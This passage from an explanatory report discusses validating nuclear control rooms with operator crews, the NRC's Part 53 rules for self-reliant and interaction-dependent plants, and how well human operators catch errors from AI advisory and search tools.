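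He would also remove important human actions from the pass/fail criteria and use them only for diagnosis, partly because the list of these actions can change completely when analysts revise the risk assessment. But after a less drastic change, NRC staff could still compare NuScale's recorded times with the new limits, so a revision doesn't necessarily make such a criterion useless.

### Making a small test harder

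A team that can test only a few crews can learn more from each trial by choosing harder scenarios. Emilie Roth, a specialist in how people think and work in complex systems, recommended "edge cases" in a talk that NEA published with the proceedings. These are situations in which several complications coincide and people and equipment are most likely to have trouble. An action that is easy in a textbook accident may be much harder if the crew is also dealing with a misleading gauge and an interrupted phone call.

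Suppose 10% of crews would fail an ordinary version of a scenario because of a poor display, and 50% would fail a harder version for the same reason. With three crews, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 27% in the ordinary version and 88% in the harder one. The team would need about 20 crews to reach 88% with the ordinary version.

A success in a hard scenario is also stronger evidence, if a crew that can handle the hard case can handle easier ones. This is plausible for workload but less so for diagnosis, because a crew may be alert during an unusual accident and misdiagnose a routine one. The workshop participants listed this question as a subject for research. They disagreed about how far to push a crew. Some wanted to increase the demands until the crew failed, which would reveal the true margin. Others thought this suited early tests better, since a regulator might not know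 how to interpret deliberately induced failures in the final test.

Roth also argued for looking outside the control room. During the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, much of the diagnosis and decision-making moved to emergency response centres. American plants have technical support centres for this purpose, but she said designers and testers had paid little attention to whether the centres give people the information they need. Even an excellent result in the control room would be little evidence of how well these centres work.

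### Putting the evidence together

O'Hara and colleagues want safety evaluators to use several kinds of evidence, such as task analyses, checks against design guidelines and crew trials, and to check whether they agree, rather than rely on the final test alone. Agreement is most convincing when the methods could fail for different reasons. NuScale's simulator and safety analysis, for example, could share an error, which would make agreement between them less convincing.

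*Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* (2017) argues that a series of evaluations during design gives more complete evidence of safety than a single test at the end, though earlier results may no longer hold once the design changes.

Someone still has to combine the results. Boring and Lau suggest a safety case, which links claims about safety to evidence, much as the Systems Usability Case does for staged tests. Britain's nuclear regulator already expects a safety case to show that the owner has assessed the hazards and put adequate protection in place.

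Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, made a similar proposal at the workshop. He wanted the team to decide first which individual results were acceptable, and then to weigh all of them together, as a court weighs evidence. He saw no universal formula for the second step. Such a judgement can take account of things that a pass mark misses, such as a crew that succeeded only by working at its limit, but it also makes it easier to explain away bad results.

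When few crews are tested, a validation team would do better to investigate every failure for its cause, as the FDA expects of device manufacturers, than to wait for a pattern. Some workshop participants thought that a single failure with no pattern behind it should count as an aberration, because a fundamental flaw should produce a pattern. This is reasonable with many crews. But if three crews are tested and a flaw defeats 10% of crews, the chance of exactly one failure is about 24%, and the chance of two or more is under 3%, so a team that waited for a pattern would nearly always miss the flaw.

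Participants also noticed a weakness in the comparison with a court. A court case has two opposing sides, but in a validation the company collects most of the evidence about its own design. The regulator therefore has to be a well-informed judge, and some participants suggested supporting it with panels of independent experts.

### What counts as reasonable confidence?

The 28 invited experts had come to Charlotte to discuss how a validation could provide "reasonable confidence" in a control room. Alice Salway of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission had informally asked people what they understood by the phrase and collected more than a dozen different answers. Most were practical, such as an expert's judgement that the results are acceptable, or a demonstration that people can do their tasks to the required standard. Only a few involved statistics, such as a 95% likelihood that the results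 from a sample reflect the true ones.

Salway thought the answer also depended on who was asking. The company that sells a control room wants to show it has met its contract. The plant's owner wants to know whether the room will work with its own staff, and the regulator wants to know whether it meets the safety rules. The regulator usually looks at only a sample of the evidence, so Salway argued that the owner should be more confident than the regulator that the design complies.

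In their analysis after the workshop, the organisers considered the two parts of "reasonable confidence" separately. Confidence comes from following accepted validation guidance and fitting the test to the particular plant. It is reasonable if the team has done enough testing to stop, but the organisers could not say how much is enough. The available guidance called for several crews and a range of scenarios, but gave little help with how many of each to use or how to reach an overall conclusion. The organisers also rejected the usual statistical criterion, a fixed error rate, as a way of judging a whole design. NEA's later work on multi-stage validation took up one of these gaps.

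Without an agreed threshold, regulators decide case by case. Salway described a Canadian non-power reactor where a full validation was not feasible until the system was in place. The commission's staff accepted converging evidence from the design work instead, and the owner commissioned the system before validating it. Both had judged the risks to be low. The same evidence would be a much weaker basis for starting a large power reactor, where a mistake could do far more harm.

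Some of the missing evidence may already exist in the data plants collect from licensing exams, emergency drills, start-up tests and daily operation. Participants at the workshop said that, as far as they knew, nobody had compared such data with the conclusions of a validation to see whether the predictions had held up. Lau proposed a shared databank of results from simulator training, which would show how much crews normally vary and give testers a baseline for a new design. It could also show whether the three crews in a validation were typical of the people who now run the plant, though it would not show how crews behave in a real accident.

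## Do automation and AI remove the need to test with people?

A simulator and trained crews are expensive whatever the size of the reactor, so a company planning to sell reactors of a few megawatts has a strong financial reason to avoid a full validation. Some companies also make a technical argument that testing operators can reveal little about safety if the reactor stays safe whatever they do.

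### A reactor that needs no help

In the feedwater example, the crew had to make sure water was carrying away the heat left after shutdown. Engineers can design a small reactor so that this heat escapes through the vessel wall into the surrounding air, and nobody has to start a pump or read a flow gauge.

The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), which guides the staff who review new plants, lists ways these plants may differ from existing ones. Some will arrive from a factory and run for years without refuelling. Some may have no control room, only a simple panel on site or elsewhere. Some may have no licensed operators, and their safety analyses may not rely on any human action.

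In the earlier calculation for starting a pump by hand, the crew's 5% chance of failure was multiplied by the frequency of the accident. If the fuel stays cool whether or not anyone starts the pump, that 5% could rise to 50% without affecting the result, so measuring it in a crew test would no longer matter. Fewer controls also give people fewer ways to do harm. The operators at Three Mile Island cut off water that the reactor needed, but they could not have cut off cooling that came from the air around the vessel.

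The argument is good for the actions the safety analysis covers. But it assumes that the cooling works as the engineers calculated, that the equipment is in the condition they assumed, and that nobody has interfered with it. A maintenance worker who leaves a cover over an air duct could defeat the cooling without touching a control.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation changes people's work instead of simply removing it. Designers often automate a task because they consider operators unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with the results. Operators also have to do whatever tasks the designers don't know how to automate.

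The main task left to operators is to watch the automation and take over if it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. People also lose skills they rarely use, and taking over when something unusual has gone wrong requires more skill than normal operation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

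Suppose a plant has ten disturbances a year that operators must handle, and five crews share the shifts, so each crew handles two a year. If new automation handles nine of the ten, each crew handles one every five years. That one will probably be hard, because designers tend to automate the easy cases first.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills fade in this way. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may account for part of the drop.

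Passive cooling creates a similar problem for reactor operators. Staff can start a standby pump periodically and watch the flow, which tests the pump and gives them practice. According to the NRC guidance, a passive system may have nothing to start, and opening its valves doesn't fully test it without the heat that drives the flow. In a real event, the flow may also be too slow for operators to confirm easily that the system is working. The NRC staff therefore expect plants to rely more on simulators to familiarize operators with passive systems. Tests of such a plant need to focus less on whether the crew can start the cooling and more on whether they can tell if it has failed.

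### Maintainers and remote staff

Automatic and passive systems also depend on the people who inspect, calibrate and repair them. New designs can make that work harder. The NRC staff describe a design with its coolant pumps inside the reactor vessel, where workers would replace the seals in a confined space among radioactive parts. In two designs cooled by liquid sodium, workers would service the steam generators wearing special protective equipment in an inert atmosphere. These conditions can delay maintenance or lead to mistakes, and a control room simulator would not reveal either problem.

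Remote operation raises the question of how many reactors one person can supervise. The NRC staff cite studies in which drone operators sometimes concentrated on one aircraft and neglected the others, or missed important changes in them.

The more reactors an operator supervises, the more often two or more will need attention at once. Suppose each reactor needs attention 2% of the time, at random and independently of the others. With 5 reactors, these demands overlap about 0.4% of the time. With 20, they overlap 6% of the time, or about ten hours a week. The overlap could be greater if a storm or software fault affected many sites together. Refineries bring in extra staff during busy periods, which is harder if the nearest qualified person is hundreds of kilometres away. The NRC staff want applicants to justify plans for supervising several reactors, for example with simulations.

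### Two kinds of plant under Part 53

American rules now recognise that some plants depend on their operators much more than others. In March 2026 the NRC finalised 10 CFR Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any type. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that this was more than a year before the legal deadline at the end of 2027. The framework is optional, and companies can still apply under the older rules, Parts 50 and 52, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

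Part 53 divides plants into two classes. To qualify as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", a plant must meet five conditions in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026):

- It meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of an event.
- The risk assessment shows acceptable results for the events analysed, also without human action.
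- The analysis of the plant's functions shows that none of those needed for safety relies on a credited human action.
- Plausible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and nobody has to operate them by hand if equipment fails.
- The plant has adequate defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, without any important human actions.

The condition about human errors is particularly demanding because the company must show both that people don't have to operate the protection and that they can't defeat it.

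All other plants are "interaction-dependent". The main differences for operators are as follows.

| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | The NRC licenses each one individually | Anyone who holds the job and meets the requirements has a general licence |
| Role in safety | Operators may have to act to limit an accident | The safety case relies on no operator action to limit an accident |
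| Staffing plan | Human factors analyses must support the number, posts and qualifications of operators | The plan must provide for continual monitoring and for someone to be responsible at all times |
| Medical standards | Stricter, because operators may have safety functions | No comparable requirement |
| Emergency shutdown | Operators can shut the reactor down at once from where they are | The same |

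Even a self-reliant plant therefore has operators. The eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) allows them to handle the controls and direct each other's work. They also decide whether equipment is fit for use, oversee maintenance, check that radioactive releases stay within limits, and declare emergencies. A plant could meet all five conditions and still have crews that declare an emergency too late, as two NuScale crews did. This is because the conditions concern how the reactor responds to an accident and don't cover how quickly people outside the plant hear about it.

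### What an applicant can leave out

The NRC staff's guidance for the new rules, also final since March 2026, lets reviewers tailor the human factors review to the plant. Reviewers can also use it for small, non-water-cooled and micro reactors under the older rules. The review has five steps. To illustrate them, suppose a company wants to put a small air-cooled reactor beside a mine and supervise it from a city, using software that guides the operator through each procedure and carries out some of the steps.

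Reviewers first describe the plant and people's role in it, including during maintenance and emergencies. They then choose features that deserve attention because they matter to safety or nobody has much experience with them. Here they might choose the remote link and the procedure software. For each feature, they select which of the company's human factors studies to examine, such as the task analysis for the software. They then pick the standards that apply and draw up a plan and timetable.

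Before leaving a study out, reviewers ask what could go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. For example, if they skipped the analysis of which steps the procedure software should automate, the company could have given the software a step that needs human judgement without anyone noticing. This is less likely if the software is familiar, the company's team has a good record, and a later test would probably expose the mistake.

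The company doesn't have to carry out every activity on the NRC's standard list of 12, so a full integrated system validation is not automatically necessary. Three parts of the review normally remain for every operating licence:

- the analysis of the plant's functions and how the company divided them between people and equipment;
- the staffing plan;
- the method the company used to identify important human actions, even if it found none.

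The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) also requires the company's design to reflect the state of the art in human factors wherever people's work supports safety or the emergency response, including outside the control room. Operators must have a direct indication of the status of safety equipment, such as whether a relief valve is actually open. The company must also describe how staff will run the plant in normal conditions and emergencies, and how they will manage maintenance and tests.

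Checking the method used to identify important human actions matters most when a company claims its plant needs no people. The NRC staff warn that companies with highly automated designs may not have done the task analysis that would reveal important jobs, such as monitoring the automation for faults or lining up valves after maintenance. A company could then report no important human actions simply because it had not looked for them properly.

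If the company did no human factors work on a feature that reviewers consider important, the reviewers can compare the design with published guidelines or, if necessary, request a test such as an integrated system validation. They are also supposed to check whether a company with a new staffing model has tested it or plans to. Reviewers have a good deal of discretion, so two of them could reasonably reach different decisions about the reactor at the mine, and a company may not know early in the design whether it will need a simulator and crews.

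### Objections from both sides

Before the rule became final, industry groups complained that it still asked for too much. Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, called the human factors requirements "astoundingly excessive" and said they had no clear criteria for success. It also thought the NRC was fixated on operators and had ignored how automated future reactors would be. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, argued that requiring particular analyses would freeze methods at the current state of the art.

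In its response to comments, the NRC (2026) said it needed these analyses because the new rule no longer prescribes a standard crew. If a company chooses its own staffing, reviewers have to know what the staff will do. The agency expects little additional human factors review for self-reliant designs. It also made some concessions, including dropping a requirement that companies specify how many people would do support work such as maintenance.

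The Nuclear Energy Institute also wanted a time limit in the test for self-reliance. It proposed that a plant should qualify if it could go 72 hours, or alternatively seven days, without human action as a first layer of protection. The NRC refused because the plant has to reach a safe end state without relying on people, however long that takes. This is consistent, since a plant that needs human action on the fourth day still relies on people. But a crew with three days to act is in a far better position than one with ten minutes, and the two classes do not reflect that difference. Reviewers can still consider it when they decide how much to examine.

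Other commenters feared that the rule required too little. New York's state energy authority, NYSERDA, opposed the new class of operators and wanted them to be licensed and medically checked like other operators. The NRC answered that they do hold a licence, though not an individual one, and that their minimal effect on safety justifies less oversight. NYSERDA also worried that giving each plant its own staffing plan would make it harder for the public to understand what each plant had to do. The NRC considers this unavoidable with such varied designs, and the approved plans will be public.

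The draft required operators at self-reliant plants to be able to shut down the reactor from wherever they were, but didn't require this at plants that depend more on their operators. A commenter pointed out that those operators might also work off site, and the NRC applied the requirement to both classes of plant.

The rules may change again. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final versions within 18 months, by November 2026. In 2026 the NRC proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) also lists a separate rule for microreactors, which the agency planned to propose in March.

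Another final rule from the NRC makes it easier for companies to support a commercial design with evidence from a demonstration reactor that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorised. If the demonstration shows that the reactor cools itself, that would strongly support a self-reliant design. The demonstration would be weaker evidence about staffing if the engineers who built the reactor ran it but a remote operator with 20 sites will run the commercial version.

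### Search, advice and control

"Automation" and "AI" cover very different uses in a nuclear plant. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) distinguishes these uses by how much people still decide, from software that gives a person information to software that runs something without human involvement.

Document search is at the low end. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it would install Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and planned to roll it out during 2025. Staff use the tool to search the plant's large collection of technical documents, and it does not operate equipment. The main danger is that someone acts on an outdated or irrelevant document, so a suitable test would give staff realistic questions, include some for which the tool returns the wrong document, and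 count how often staff notice.

Advice to operators is riskier because they may have only minutes to judge it. The US government's Argonne National Laboratory has developed PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses faults by comparing a plant's readings with predictions from physical models of its equipment. Engineers can test the accuracy of such a program on recorded or simulated faults. To find out whether it helps a crew, they also need to test operators in a simulator with and without it. These tests need to include faults that the program diagnoses wrongly, because a crew could find a wrong diagnosis in writing even more persuasive than the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island.

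The law limits automation most tightly in reactor control. Under Part 50, only licensed operators may handle the controls that change the rate of the chain reaction. Part 53 lets automatic equipment adjust a reactor's power to follow demand under certain conditions, but a licensed operator has to monitor it. A company that wants to run a reactor without any licensed operators must ask for an exemption. The NRC staff have no specific guidance for reviewing fully automated systems, or for letting unlicensed people do work that the regulations reserve for licensed ones. They also lack guidance on designing "adaptive automation", which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change, and on what should trigger those shifts.

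None of these limits depends on whether the software uses AI. The NRC told commenters that it considers whether a plant relies on an operator for safety, not how autonomous the plant is. One commenter wanted the rule to name digital software as a protection for self-reliant plants against human error. The agency declined because it wanted highly robust protection, such as inherent features of the reactor. Replacing an operator with a program does not by itself make a plant self-reliant, though companies may still argue that their automation is robust enough.

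### Testing software together with its users

The US Defense Department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, updated in 2023, requires realistic tests of hardware and software, and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Testing the software alone could not show that a system meets these requirements. After later changes, a crew's experience with the old version may be a poor guide to the new one, and the department tests again to confirm that safety features still work. Retesting is especially important for software that learns from new data.

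The human readiness scale also needs some adaptation for AI. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, propose that a project meet a technical and a social criterion before it leaves each of the nine levels. Their example is a program that ranks maintenance jobs by urgency. Engineers, technicians and managers interpret the same failure records differently, and the program is meant to make the ranking more consistent while people keep control of it.

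At level 1, the developers identify the records the program will need, and study who will use the program and how those people read the records. At level 2, they clean and label the data and choose design guidelines for the interface. At level 3, they plan experiments to select a model, and decide how the program should show staff that a job is urgent. At level 4, they train the model until it is accurate enough, and maintenance staff try a simple prototype. In the last three levels, the developers check the model's accuracy and the users' experience in real work, and keep checking in case either gets worse.

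Separate criteria are sensible because a single average score could hide a program that is accurate but impossible to understand. They also suit AI because its behaviour depends on data. If the plant installs new pumps with a different pattern of failures, the program may become less accurate while staff trust it as much as before. But Yalim and Handley offer a worked illustration and do not measure whether projects that use the two criteria turn out better. They also acknowledge that software that keeps learning is a challenge for the scale, since a level the project has passed may no longer describe the current program.

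### Do people and AI do better together?

Safety plans for AI often rely on a person to check its output. This works only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, at least on the errors that matter.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better by itself, the person or the AI. That second gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which is modest but statistically significant. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed signs of gains. Explaining the AI's answers or displaying its confidence made no significant difference.

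How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment, people sorted pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The people sorting birds could apparently tell when to trust the AI, while those judging hotel reviews too often overruled it when it was right.

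The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. If the pattern still holds, better AI would make the hotel case more common, because AI would outperform people more often. Newer systems might also be better at explaining their output or signalling when they need help, so the old average may not apply to them.

A later experiment suggests that lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some could use one of three AI chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5%, no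 better than the control group. Users often left out important details or did not follow good suggestions.

The participants were not trained operators, and the chatbots dated from 2024. A crew that had practised with a diagnostic program would probably do better. Still, the gap of 60 percentage points came entirely from the interaction, because the chatbots and scenarios were the same in both cases. The researchers also found that standard medical exams and simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people. A developer who validated a system with a computer model of a crew instead of a real one could miss problems in the same way.

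### What a human check is worth

A careful operator can make a system less accurate. Suppose an AI adviser gives 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The operator catches 90 of the wrong ones but also rejects 2% of the 9,900 correct ones. The 10 missed errors and 198 wrongly rejected recommendations make 208 mistakes, compared with 100 if the operator had accepted every recommendation.

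Whether this is a bad result depends on the consequences. If accepting a wrong recommendation could damage the reactor and rejecting a correct one only causes an unnecessary shutdown, the plant is much safer, because dangerous mistakes have fallen from 100 to 10. But if the correct recommendation was to keep the cooling water running, rejecting it could be just as dangerous. A company that relies on an overseer therefore has to measure how often the overseer accepts wrong recommendations and rejects correct ones, and how much harm each mistake causes.

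The operator overseeing the AI also needs independent information. If the AI and the operator's display use the same faulty sensor, the display will match the AI's output, and the operator's approval will add almost nothing. The operator also needs enough time to check and a way to act on a doubt. The shutdown requirement in Part 53 provides the simplest such way.

These things can only be measured with people. By the same formula used for crews, 29 different overseers would all have to catch a particular error for testers to be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar people would catch it. Hundreds of runs with the AI alone would not reduce that number.

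Like crews in a validation, operators overseeing automation will be unusually alert if they expect trouble. If one recommendation in ten is wrong in the simulator, they will soon learn to check everything, but in a plant where one in a thousand is wrong, they may stop checking after a few months. Long periods without errors would make the simulator test more realistic. After the plant opens, its owner could also include occasional wrong recommendations in regular simulator training. This would show whether operators were still catching errors and give them practice at doing so, which they rarely get when the automation is good.
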